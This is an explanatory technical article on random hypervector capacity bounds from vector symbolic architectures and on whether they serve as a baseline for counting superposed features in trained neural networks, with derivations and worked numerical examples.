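# Random hypervector capacity bounds as a baseline for the number of features in trained neural networks

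## Hypervectors, features and the meanings of capacity

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) is a scheme for computing with long vectors in place of symbols. Each symbol has its own hypervector, a vector of hundreds to thousands of components, usually drawn at random. Adding several hypervectors yields one vector of the same length, and comparing that vector with the original hypervectors shows which symbols went into the sum. This stops working once the sum contains too many symbols. Since the 1990s, VSA researchers have calculated the maximum number by comparing the signal from one stored symbol with the noise from all the others.

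People who study the inside of trained neural networks describe a network's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) in very similar terms, as a sum of directions, one for each property of the input. Many of them think that networks represent far more properties than they have dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of these properties, or features, to count, but one could use the VSA calculation to estimate their number from the network's width. That calculation assumes random directions, and a network learns its directions, so it is unclear whether the estimate is still a useful baseline for how many features per dimension a trained network has.

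### Adding random codes

Three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, each made of 10,000 random signs (+1 or −1), can represent the symbols *cat*, *dog* and *cup*. Kanerva (2026) uses this dimension as his standard example in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*. The sum $s = a + b$ stores *cat* and *dog*.

To find out whether *cat* is in the sum, take the inner product of $s$ with the code for *cat*:

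$$a \cdot s = a \cdot a + a \cdot b.$$

The first term is exactly 10,000. The second is a sum of 10,000 random signs, with mean zero and standard deviation 100, so the total is close to 10,000. The same is true for *dog*. For *cup*, both terms are sums of random signs and the total is typically within a few hundred of zero, so *cup* was clearly not included.

With 100 components, the same test gives about 100 for a stored symbol and noise of about 14 for an absent one. That is still adequate for three symbols, but among ten thousand absent symbols, about two would score above 50 by chance.

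The method works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $d$ (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*). A designer can therefore add a symbol by drawing another random vector, without changing the dimension.

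Retrieval also needs a list of the codes, which VSA researchers call the item memory. The usual procedure compares the stored vector $s$ with every entry and returns the most similar one. Without the list, the 10,000 integers in $s$, each between −2 and 2, can't be matched to codes.

Sums lose grouping and order, since $(a+b)+(c+e)$ is the same vector as $(a+c)+(b+e)$. VSAs therefore have a second operation, binding, which combines two hypervectors into a new one that in most schemes resembles neither, for example by multiplying them component by component. Kanerva describes an experiment that uses addition and binding to recognise languages. He and his colleagues gave random codes to 26 letters and the space, encoded each three-letter sequence by shuffling and multiplying its letter codes, and added up all the sequences in about a million bytes of text per language. This produced a 10,000-component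 profile for each of 21 languages. By comparing test sentences with the profiles, they correctly identified the language of 97.3% of 21,000 sentences, after a single pass over the data on a laptop.

### Features as directions

On the neural network side the central word is "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use it for things like a curve in an image or the gender of a word, and they concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. A workable one is: a property of the input whose value the network represents, in the simplest model as a multiple of one direction in activation space. Write $n$ for the number of features that can occur, $d$ for the number of dimensions, and $k$ for the number of features active on one input. The additive model is then

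$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $x_i$ is the feature's value on this input, zero if the feature is absent. The $x_i$ may be complicated nonlinear functions of the text or image. Only the step from the feature values to $h$ is linear.

The "linear representation hypothesis" holds that real networks work this way. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from it in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of a production language model, and add the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks use nearly orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis probably doesn't hold for everything networks represent. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to quantities in language models that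 vary along curved surfaces and to concepts that take up several dimensions, and say that the evidence leaves open how common these are.

If $n$ is greater than $d$, some directions have to overlap. At most $d$ nonzero vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal, so at least one pair among $d+1$ of them has a nonzero inner product. For directions of unit length, that inner product is the overlap of the pair. Its effect shows up on reading a feature back. The simplest way to do so is the one from the *cat* and *dog* example, the inner product of the stored vector with the feature's own direction (a matched-filter readout):

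$$w_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j.$$

The sum on the right is the interference, which the VSA literature calls crosstalk. It depends on the overlaps and on which other features are active.

Shi and colleagues illustrate all of this with three unit directions in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that every overlap is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The first is correct, and the other two are interference on absent features. If all three features are active with value 1, the directions cancel and $h = 0$. An input with no active features gives the same vector, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

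Superposition is a property of the directions $w_i$ and is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, which is easier to observe directly. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, as single neurons in trained networks often do. Superposition would explain this, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. A rotation can also produce them. For example, if two features lie on orthogonal directions, one per neuron, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, while the overlap between the directions stays zero.

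A count of directions alone is also of little use, because a plane can contain a million different vectors. Shi and colleagues therefore follow earlier work and call a set of features superposed only if each direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

### The shared model and the missing list

The additive model of a network's activations becomes the VSA sum when every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and the entries of each $w_i$ are random signs. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) write their stored vectors as a matrix of codes times a mostly zero vector, even for sequences, where each combination of a symbol and a position gets its own column. A sequence of $k$ symbols from an alphabet of $q$ then has $n = qk$ possible features, of which $k$ are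 active.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, reach the same conclusion by studying neural networks. A network that learns to reverse sequences has to distinguish 2,1,7 from 2,7,1, and a plain sum of digit vectors can't do that. Their small recurrent networks handle sequences of six positions over 20 symbols in a 256-dimensional hidden state. One could describe such a state using 120 features, one for each pair of symbol and position, or using 26 vectors, 20 for symbols and 6 for positions, plus a rule for binding them. Zhang and McCoy fitted a description of the second kind to the hidden states and gave the result to the network's decoder in place of the real state. The output was correct 99.97% of the time, averaged over architectures and tasks. Both counts are defensible for the same network, so any claim about "the number of features"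 needs a definition of a feature.

The two fields differ mainly in what the observer knows. A VSA designer draws the codes and keeps the list of them. Kanerva warns that building representations by explicit calculation is "fundamentally different" from what happens in a deep network during training. In a trained network, the observer has neither the directions nor the list of properties that go with them, and has to estimate both, for example with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations. The readout also differs, because a VSA is read by searching the item memory, while in a network the readout is whatever the next layer computes.

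Kleyko and colleagues note in their survey that independent random vectors make sense for unrelated symbols, but that fully random codes lead to no useful behaviour in many problems. Designers then build in the similarities by hand. The features of a language model, such as those for the days of the week, are related, so there is reason to suspect from the start that random directions would not suit a network even if it could have them.

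### A trained model with visible directions

To compare learned directions with random ones, it helps to have a network where training picks the directions and the observer can still see them. Elhage and colleagues built one, and it has become the standard experimental model. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to reproduce it on the other side:

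$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values, which Elhage and colleagues think of as the neurons of an imaginary larger network in which each feature has its own neuron. The matrix $W$ maps this list to $d$ dimensions, with $d < n$, and its columns are the feature directions $w_i$.

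The data are synthetic. Each $x_i$ is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. In most experiments all features share the same activation probability $p$, so that $pn$ of them are active on an average input. Features can differ in importance, a weight $I_i$ in the training loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

One typical configuration has $n = 20$, $d = 5$ and $I_i = 0.7^i$, so importance falls quickly from one feature to the next. A larger one has $n = 80$, $d = 20$ and $I_i = 0.9^i$.

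Written out for one feature, the reconstruction is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

This is again the matched-filter readout, with its interference, followed by a bias and a cut-off at zero (the ReLU). A negative bias lets the model discard small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues also train a version without the ReLU for comparison. The columns of $W$ need not have unit length, and the model can drop a feature by shrinking its column to zero. The model can therefore represent fewer features than the data contains, and the length of each column shows which features it represents.

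### What "capacity" can mean

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that are called capacity or come up in discussions of it. Comparing random codes with trained networks requires four of them, and confusing these is probably the easiest mistake to make in this area.

People usually want to know the number of features stored, $n$. This number alone is nearly unconstrained, because exponentially many directions fit into $d$ dimensions with small overlaps. But small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that the features can be read from a sum of many directions, so $n$ is not very informative without the number of features active together.

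VSA researchers often mean that number, $k$, when they ask how much a hypervector holds. Kanerva puts the number of vectors that one can encode in a single vector and readily decode at fewer than ten, about the size of a "chunk" in human working memory. His vectors have 10,000 components, and the supply of codes is practically endless.

A stricter count is the number of features that can be read back per dimension, which Shi and colleagues call the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder of a given type can recover to within a stated error, divided by $d$. They measure the error for each feature as the mean squared difference between its true and decoded values, divided by the feature's variance. The packing degree depends on the type of decoder, the error tolerance and the statistics of the features, so a figure for features per dimension is incomplete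 without them.

Bits per dimension is an information-theoretic measure of capacity. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025) defines the information capacity of a hypervector as the most information that can be decoded from it, and divides this by the number of components to get a rate. The decodable information may be much less than the vector contains. For example, the sum of two random sign vectors has an entropy of 1.5 bits per component, but *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) puts the recoverable part at about 0.5 bits; the rest cannot be recovered because the codes are added together.

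These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a vector of 1,000 dimensions holds exactly one symbol out of a million. The closest match in the item memory is always the right one, so all million features are readable, a thousand for each dimension. But picking one item out of a million conveys only about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per dimension. Compare this with the decoding experiments of Kleyko and colleagues, who stored whole sequences in 500 dimensions and reached 1.40 bits per dimension with an alphabet of 5 symbols and 1.26 bits with an alphabet of 100:

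| | One symbol out of a million | Sequences over 5 symbols | Sequences over 100 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions, $d$ | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Active at once, $k$ | 1 | 300–400 | 95–300 |
| Features, $n$ | 1,000,000 | 1,500–2,000 | 9,500–30,000 |
| Features per dimension, $n/d$ | 1,000 | 3–4 | 19–60 |
| Bits per dimension | 0.02 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

(The ranges are arithmetic. A symbol out of five carries at most 2.32 bits, so 700 bits need about 300 symbols, and the longest sequences in that experiment had 400. The last column works the same way, with a maximum length of 300. Each pair of symbol and position counts as a feature.)

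Going from 5 symbols to 100 reduces the bits by a tenth and multiplies the features per dimension by at least nearly five. So we can't infer the number of features from a record in bits per dimension, and a vector can convey almost no information even when the number of features is huge.

For a trained network, we know $d$ exactly and can try to estimate $k$, but $n$ is unknown. For a fixed readout and tolerable error, the random-code calculation gives a value of $n$ from $d$ and $k$. We would like to know how far above or below that value $n$ is in a trained network with the same $d$ and $k$.

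## The signal-to-noise bound for random codes

The bound depends on how much two random directions typically overlap. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has squared overlaps with the $d$ orthogonal axes that add up to 1, because its length is 1. No axis is special, so each squared overlap is $1/d$ on average. The overlap has mean zero, since a direction and its opposite are equally likely, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions therefore typically overlap by about ±0.01, which matches the noise in the *cat* and *dog* example.

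### From overlaps to noise

Suppose that $k$ features are active with value 1 and all the others are absent. The matched-filter readout of feature $i$ is then

$$w_i\cdot h=\begin{cases}1+\sum_{j}w_i\cdot w_j & \text{if feature } i \text{ is active } (k-1 \text{ terms}),\\[4pt] \sum_{j}w_i\cdot w_j & \text{if it is absent } (k \text{ terms}),\end{cases}$$

where $j$ runs over the other active features. Every term has mean zero and variance $1/d$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to $(k-1)/d$ for an active feature and $k/d$ for an absent one. With more than a few active features the difference is negligible, and the interference acts like random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$. The signal, which is the gap between an active and an absent feature, is 1. So

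$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\sqrt{d/k}.$$

The number of features $n$ does not appear in this formula. An absent feature adds nothing to the stored vector, so a vector with 100 active features is equally noisy whether they come from a list of 200 or 200 million. The length of the list matters only for the readout, which tests every entry, so a longer list creates more chances to mistake noise for a signal.

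### A cut-off and a long list

The readouts cluster around 1 for active features and 0 for absent ones, and a cut-off at 1/2 allows the same noise margin for both. An absent feature causes a false detection if its noise exceeds 1/2, and an active feature is missed if its noise is below −1/2.

For codes made of random signs (scaled to unit length), the readout of an absent feature is a sum of $kd$ random signs, divided by $d$. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, use a standard inequality for such sums: $N$ random signs add up to $t\sqrt{N}$ or more with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. A false detection requires the $kd$ signs to add up to more than $d/2$, which corresponds to $t=\tfrac12\sqrt{d/k}$. Its probability is therefore at most

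$$e^{-d/(8k)}.$$

The same limit applies to missing an active feature. The union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances, then covers all $n$ features at once. The chance of any error is at most $n\,e^{-d/(8k)}$. Setting this equal to the largest chance $\delta$ that one is willing to accept gives

$$d = 8k\ln\frac{n}{\delta},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\delta\,e^{d/(8k)}.$$

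This is an old result. Plate, who developed one of the first VSAs, obtained the same expression, including the factor of 8, for reading all stored symbols correctly.

The dimension must grow in proportion to the number of active features $k$, but only with the logarithm of the list length $n$. With 100 active features, doubling the list requires about 555 extra dimensions, however long the list already is.

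Clarkson and colleagues derive the same form from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. They also write the stored vector as a matrix of codes times a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with $k$ ones. By the lemma, a random matrix with enough rows preserves the length of a vector to within a small relative error $\epsilon$. It therefore also preserves inner products, with an error of about $\epsilon$ times the product of the two vectors' lengths. The list for a set has length $\sqrt{k}$ and the list for a single symbol has length 1, so testing for the symbol involves an error of about $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. If this error is below 1/2, rounding to the nearest integer gives the right answer. The lemma requires a number of dimensions proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, and therefore to $k$. Testing all $n$ symbols adds a factor of $\log(n/\delta)$.

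This version doesn't specify the constant, so it gives no numerical values, but it holds for any codes with independent entries that are rarely extreme. It also covers comparing two stored sets, where the error is $\epsilon$ times the square root of the product of their sizes. To guarantee an exact count of the symbols shared by two sets of 100, the dimension has to scale with 10,000 instead of 100.

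### How much damage the bound survives

Some VSAs save memory by rounding every component of the sum to +1 or −1. Clarkson and colleagues prove that a dimension proportional to $k\ln(n/\delta)$ is still enough for testing membership. After rounding, a component agrees with the corresponding component of a stored code slightly more than half the time, with an excess proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For $k=100$ the agreement is about 54%. The readout adds up this small excess over thousands of components, and working out the constant shows that rounding requires $\pi/2$ times as many dimensions, or 57% more.

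Rounding after each addition is much worse than rounding the finished sum once. After $r$ vectors, the first one agrees with the stored result in a fraction $1/2+1/2^r$ of the components. That is 75% for two vectors and 50.1% for ten, and a few thousand components are far too few to detect an excess of 0.1%. The bound therefore still applies when the finished sum is distorted once, but not when the sum is distorted at every step.

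The bound does not require the codes to be fully independent. When a VSA binds symbols in pairs by multiplying their codes, the codes for the pairs *ab*, *bc* and *ac* depend on one another, since multiplying any two of them gives the third. Clarkson and colleagues still obtain the same $k\ln(n/\delta)$ for sets of bound pairs, provided that each key has only one value in the set. Many features built from far fewer random vectors can therefore satisfy the same bound as independent codes. This matters for networks like those of Zhang and McCoy, whose many features come from a few vectors and a binding rule.

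### Choosing a symbol for a known slot

*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) gives the most thorough version of the signal-to-noise calculation. It analyzes a network that stores a sequence in one vector. The network multiplies its state by a fixed orthogonal matrix before adding each new symbol, so a symbol effectively has a different code at every position. As before, $k$ positions and $q$ symbols give $n=qk$ possible features, with exactly one active at each position.

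They define the sensitivity $s$ as the gap between the average readouts of the right symbol and a wrong one, in units of the standard deviation. For long sequences it comes out as

$$s=\sqrt{d/k},$$

the signal-to-noise ratio from above. The distribution of the code components cancels out. Frady and colleagues simulated codes made of random signs, Gaussian numbers and complex phases, mostly with 27 symbols (the letters and the space), and all of them followed the same theory. Setting most code components to zero made no difference either, until whole codes became zero. Noise in the components costs a constant factor. For example, if one in ten components of the code used for the readout has the wrong sign, the sensitivity falls by a fifth, as if the vector had lost 36% of its dimensions.

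To read a position, the network compares the readouts of all $q$ symbols and picks the largest, a procedure called winner-take-all. The probability of picking the right symbol is

$$P_{\text{correct}}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(x+s)\big]^{q-1}\,dx.$$

In this integral $x$ is the noise in the right symbol's readout, and $\Phi(x+s)$ is the chance that one particular wrong symbol scores lower. All $q-1$ wrong symbols have to do so, hence the exponent. The integral has no closed form for more than two symbols, but for a small error probability $\varepsilon$ Frady and colleagues derive the approximation

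$$d=4k\ln\frac{q-1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The factor is 4 here and 8 in the bound for detection because the tasks differ. With a fixed cut-off, an error occurs when the noise in a single readout exceeds half the gap between active and absent, which puts $(s/2)^2/2=s^2/8$ in the exponent. In a known slot, an error occurs only when a wrong symbol scores higher than the right one. The difference between the two readouts has mean $s$ and variance 2, so the exponent is $s^2/4$. A wrong symbol that scores 0.6 is an error under the cut-off but does no harm in a slot where the right symbol scores 0.9. Frady and colleagues attribute the factor of two partly to a different approximation of the Gaussian and partly to the different set-up. Judging by the exponents, the set-up alone seems enough to explain it.

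A feature in a neural network has no known slot, and nothing guarantees that exactly one of a given group of $q$ features is active, so each of the $n$ features needs its own decision. Frady and colleagues analyze a closer case, sequences in which most positions are empty and the readout must first decide whether a position holds anything. Empty positions add no noise, so the sensitivity depends on the number of occupied positions rather than the length of the sequence. Their formula would therefore allow sequences much longer than the number of dimensions, but they warn that it is too optimistic for extremely long ones, because the codes for distant positions eventually stop being independent.

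The gain in features per dimension depends entirely on this sparsity. Frady and colleagues also treat the opposite case, in which every feature has an independent Gaussian value on every input and the readout is the plain inner product. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is then about $d/n$, so the noise is as large as the signal when there are as many features as dimensions.

### Bits per dimension

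The accuracy integral also shows how much information the vector holds. If errors are rare and the alphabet is large, $k\log_2 q$ bits fit into about $4k\ln q$ dimensions, or 0.36 bits per dimension. A tighter approximation raises this to 0.39. Plate's earlier analysis guaranteed at least 0.16.

Information per dimension peaks at a higher load, where the network gets more individual symbols wrong but stores enough extra symbols to compensate. For 27 symbols, Frady and colleagues find a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per dimension, while the best approximation for rare errors gives 0.27. Maximising the information in a vector therefore requires a different value of $k$ from storing symbols reliably.

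A single random sign vector can convey up to 1 bit per dimension if the list of codes is long enough. Adding a second vector causes interference, which reduces the capacity to the half a bit mentioned earlier. With many vectors, it falls to about 0.2 bits per dimension in a network of 100 neurons.

Frady and colleagues also tried to improve on random codes by training. They fixed the recurrent matrix of a network of 500 linear neurons and trained the codes and the readout to recall a symbol from a given number of steps back. With a small alphabet, training beat the matched filter but only matched the accuracy of the best linear readout applied to untrained random codes. With a large alphabet, accuracy was no higher than the random-code formula predicts. An earlier version of this work, *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*,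 reported no benefit from learning.

This is encouraging for using random codes as a baseline, but the symbols in the experiment were random and independent, so training had no structure in the data to exploit. The data used to train a language model has plenty of structure.

### Testing the two scaling laws

Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, tested how the required dimension depends on $k$ and $n$ for eleven VSAs. They drew 1,000 random codes, combined $k$ of them, with $k$ between 2 and 50, and returned the $k$ codes most similar to the result. They repeated this with up to 1,156 dimensions and recorded how many dimensions each VSA needed to get 99% of the answers right. The required dimension fit a straight line in $k$. With $k$ fixed at 10, $n$ could grow exponentially with the dimension without loss of accuracy, as the bound predicts.

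The slope of the lines differed between VSAs. Dense binary codes needed the most dimensions, real-valued codes needed somewhat fewer, and complex-valued codes were among those that needed the fewest. Rounding would explain the result for binary codes. Part of the advantage of complex codes arises because Schlegel and colleagues count a complex component as one dimension, whereas Frady and colleagues count it as two. Sparse binary codes also did very well, but the VSAs that used them combined vectors with a logical OR instead of addition, so the derivation above does not apply to them.

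By returning exactly $k$ codes, the test assumes that the reader knows $k$. Someone who inspects a network's activations usually doesn't.

### An example with 4,096 dimensions

A vector with $d=4096$ and $k=100$ active features has a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{40.96}=6.4$, so the cut-off at one half is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean of an absent feature. Gaussian noise exceeds this cut-off with probability 0.000687. Accepting ten false detections per input, or 10% of $k$, therefore allows $10/0.000687$, or about 14,600 features, which is 3.6 per dimension.

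With 20 active features, the ratio is 14.3 and the cut-off is 7.2 standard deviations away. The probability of a false detection drops to about $4.2\times10^{-13}$. Allowing two false detections per input gives a capacity of about 4.8 trillion features, more than a billion per dimension.

| Active features, $k$ | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 14.3 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
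| False detections allowed | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of a false detection, per absent feature | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 |
| Features, $n$ | 4.8 trillion | 1.7 million | 14,600 | 1,700 |
| Features per dimension, $n/d$ | 1.2 billion | 405 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

(These figures treat all $n$ features as absent, which slightly overstates the number of false detections. They use the exact Gaussian tail. The simpler limit $e^{-d/(8k)}$ is safe but loose, and would permit only about 1,700 features at $k=100$.)

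At $k=100$, the readout has about a 6% chance of missing at least one of the 100 active features, even before it tests any absent ones. Shortening the list of features therefore cannot bring the chance of any error down to 1%. To read all 14,600 features with that reliability, the vector would need about 9,300 dimensions, or the number of active features would have to fall to 43.

The position of the cut-off matters even more. One half is a poor choice when absent features greatly outnumber active ones. With 14,600 features, it produces ten false detections and only 0.07 missed features on average. Raising the cut-off to 0.61 brings both numbers to about 0.6. A higher cut-off can also allow more features in total. At 0.8, the readout misses ten of the 100 active features, but the total can reach 67 million before it produces ten false detections.

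Capacity is higher still when the slots are known. With $d=4096$ and $k=100$, the integral of Frady and colleagues gives 90% accuracy for an alphabet of about three million symbols per slot, or 300 million features in total. So with the same vector and $k$, and about ten mistakes of each permitted kind, $n$ can be 14,600, 67 million or 300 million, depending on how one reads the vector and which mistakes one accepts.

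The amount of information varies far less than $n$. It takes about 860 bits to specify which 100 features out of 14,600 are active, and about 780 bits to specify 20 out of 4.8 trillion. Both are close to 0.2 bits per dimension. The vector can hold a roughly fixed number of bits, and each active feature takes up about $\log_2(n/k)$ of them, so making $n$ a thousand times larger adds only about ten bits per active feature.

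The bound is therefore much more useful for estimating $k$ than for estimating $n$. If we knew only that the list for a 4,096-dimensional vector had between 14,600 and 4.8 trillion entries, we could still conclude that the vector supports between 20 and 100 active features at this error rate. But a small uncertainty about $k$ makes an estimate of $n$ almost meaningless, because going from 20 active features to 22 reduces the permitted number of features tenfold.

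### What the baseline assumes

Anyone who uses $d=8k\ln(n/\delta)$, or the version that tolerates some errors, as a baseline for a trained network makes the following assumptions:

- The readout is a matched filter with a cut-off. Other readouts can recover more features from the same vector, and the bound covers a typical set of active features, not every possible set.
- The directions are independent random draws, or close enough to give a mean squared overlap of $1/d$ and interference that tends to cancel. Training could make the overlaps between features smaller or larger than this.
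- All features are equally strong when active, and equally frequent. A feature with value 1/2 sits right at the cut-off, so the readout misses it about half the time. Moving the cut-off to 1/4 would help, but restoring the old margin in standard deviations takes four times as many dimensions.
- Features are active independently of one another. With truly random codes this matters only through the variation in $k$, because the codes have nothing to do with which features occur together. With learned directions it matters much more, since training can respond to these patterns.
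- We know $k$, and it is about the same for every input. For the vector in the example, an input with 120 active features instead of 100 already has two and a half times the rate of false detections, and for language models $k$ is itself an uncertain estimate.

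## How the readout changes the number of readable features

The random-code bound assumes a threshold readout, and its guarantee covers only typical active sets. Changing these two choices can change the number of readable features by a large factor. Published capacity results that seem to contradict one another often differ only in these choices.

### Two features on one axis

In the smallest example, from Shi and colleagues, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a single dimension with directions +1 and −1, so the stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

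Now read the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first is active, $h=1$ and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only the second is active, they are 0 and 1, and on an empty input they are both 0. The readout fails only when both features are active, because then $h=0$, as on an empty input. This happens with probability $p^2$ and costs a squared error of 1 per feature. The variance of a feature is $p(1-p)$, so the fraction of it that the readout explains is

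$$R^2 = 1-\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p=0.01$ this is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Storing one feature exactly and dropping the other gives a total squared error of $p$, while sharing the axis gives $2p^2$, so sharing is better whenever $p<1/2$.

A linear readout can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant. The best one explains a fraction of the variance of $x_1$ equal to its squared correlation with $h$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute equally to the variance of $h$, that fraction is 1/2 for every $p$, however rare the features are. The best linear estimate of a rare $x_1$ is close to $h/2$, which is about 1/2 when the first feature is active and −1/2 when the second is.

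*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for cases where some decoder recovers a feature to a given accuracy but no linear decoder does. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe (a linear readout that a researcher fits to a network's activations) can therefore score badly on a feature that the network represents well.

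### Poor values and good detection

The limit of 1/2 is a special case of a more general limit. Suppose there are $n$ independent, equally frequent features, each with variance $\sigma^2$. A linear readout turns the feature values $x$ into estimates $Mx$, where $M$ is an $n\times n$ matrix. The estimates are perfect only if $M$ is the identity, which has rank $n$. But the values pass through $d$ dimensions, so $M$ has rank at most $d$. The nearest such matrix to the identity preserves $d$ directions in the space of feature values and deletes the other $n-d$. The total squared error is therefore at least $\sigma^2(n-d)$, out of a total variance of $\sigma^2 n$. The best linear readout thus explains at most $d/n$ of the variance on average.

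A cleverer arrangement of directions can't raise this average. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, work with a quantity called the leverage of a feature,

$$\ell_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i .$$

For independent, equally frequent features, a feature's leverage is the fraction of its variance that the best linear readout explains. The leverages of all $n$ features always add up to $d$, so a code can raise the leverage of some features only by lowering that of others.

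A cut-off can read a million features in 4,096 dimensions almost perfectly, even though $d/n$ is only 0.4%. With $k=37$ active features, the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{37/4096}=0.095$, so a cut-off at 1/2 is more than five standard deviations above the mean for an absent feature. The readout makes about 0.07 false detections per input across the million features. If it outputs 1 above the cut-off and 0 below, it explains over 99% of the variance.

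The two percentages are compatible because nearly all features are absent from nearly all inputs. A feature that is active on 37 inputs in a million has a variance of 0.000037. Interference is present on every input, and its variance of 0.009 is about 240 times larger. A linear readout must either leave this interference in its estimates or shrink them all almost to zero, and shrinking gives the smaller squared error. The cut-off removes the interference on absent features and keeps the active features.

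The average leverage, $d/n$, also doesn't distinguish a good code from a useless one. Borobia and colleagues consider a code made of several copies of the same set of orthogonal directions. With ten copies, every feature has a leverage of 1/10, about the same as in a random code with ten features per dimension. But ten features share each direction, so no readout can identify which of them is active.

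All this depends on the features being independent. If the two features on one axis always satisfied $x_2 = 1-x_1$, then $h$ would equal $2x_1-1$ and a linear readout would recover both exactly. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear readout can also exactly recover any number of features whose values vary in only $d$ dimensions.

### What a Wiener filter adds

The matched filter is usually not the best linear readout. In a tight frame, the code's unit directions are spread so evenly that $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity. Shi and colleagues show that for such a code, with independent, equally frequent features, the matched filter's squared error is $n/d$ times that of the best linear readout, or ten times as large with ten features per dimension.

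For a tight frame, the best linear readout is the matched filter multiplied by $d/n$. Shrinking the estimates lowers the squared error but doesn't affect detection, because the cut-off can be shrunk by the same factor. The lower error is therefore no reason to avoid matched filters for detection in this case.

For other codes, the best readout, called the Wiener filter, also points in different directions. It multiplies the matched filter by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the stored vector, which suppresses directions that carry a lot of interference. VSA models avoid it because inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation. Frady and colleagues find that it improves on the matched filter mainly when $n$ is at most about $d$. In that range the directions are generally linearly independent, so a linear readout can cancel the interference completely. Only noise in the neurons then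 limits how precisely it can recover the stored values.

The benefit shrinks gradually once $n$ exceeds $d$. Scale each readout so that its own feature reads 1. Borobia and colleagues show that the mean squared interference from another feature is then at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)} \approx \frac1d-\frac1n ,$$

and that the best linear readout comes within 0.05% of this limit for seven random codes with 4.5 to 85 features per dimension. The matched filter has a mean squared interference of $1/d$ on a random code. A Wiener filter therefore removes a fraction $d/n$ of the noise variance: half of it at two features per dimension, a tenth at ten, and 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

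Because $n$ is sensitive to noise, even a modest noise reduction can matter. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features and ten tolerated false detections, the matched filter could handle about 14,600 features, or 3.6 per dimension. The same Gaussian calculation with the Wiener filter's lower noise gives about 32,000, or 7.9 per dimension. The Wiener filter adds nothing with 20 active features, where the matched filter already allowed trillions.

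### Most sets and every set

The signal-to-noise calculation relies on overlaps between features partly cancelling. In 4,096 dimensions, typical overlaps of ±1/64 from 37 active features add up to about $\sqrt{37}/64=0.095$ if their signs vary at random. If all the signs agree, the sum is $37/64=0.58$, enough to push an absent feature over the cut-off. With $k$ active features, interference therefore grows like $\sqrt{k}$ when the signs are random and like $k$ when they agree.

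A typical-case guarantee covers most randomly drawn sets of active features, but it can fail for the rare sets whose directions all overlap with the same feature in the same way. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every set, including any chosen deliberately to have such overlaps.

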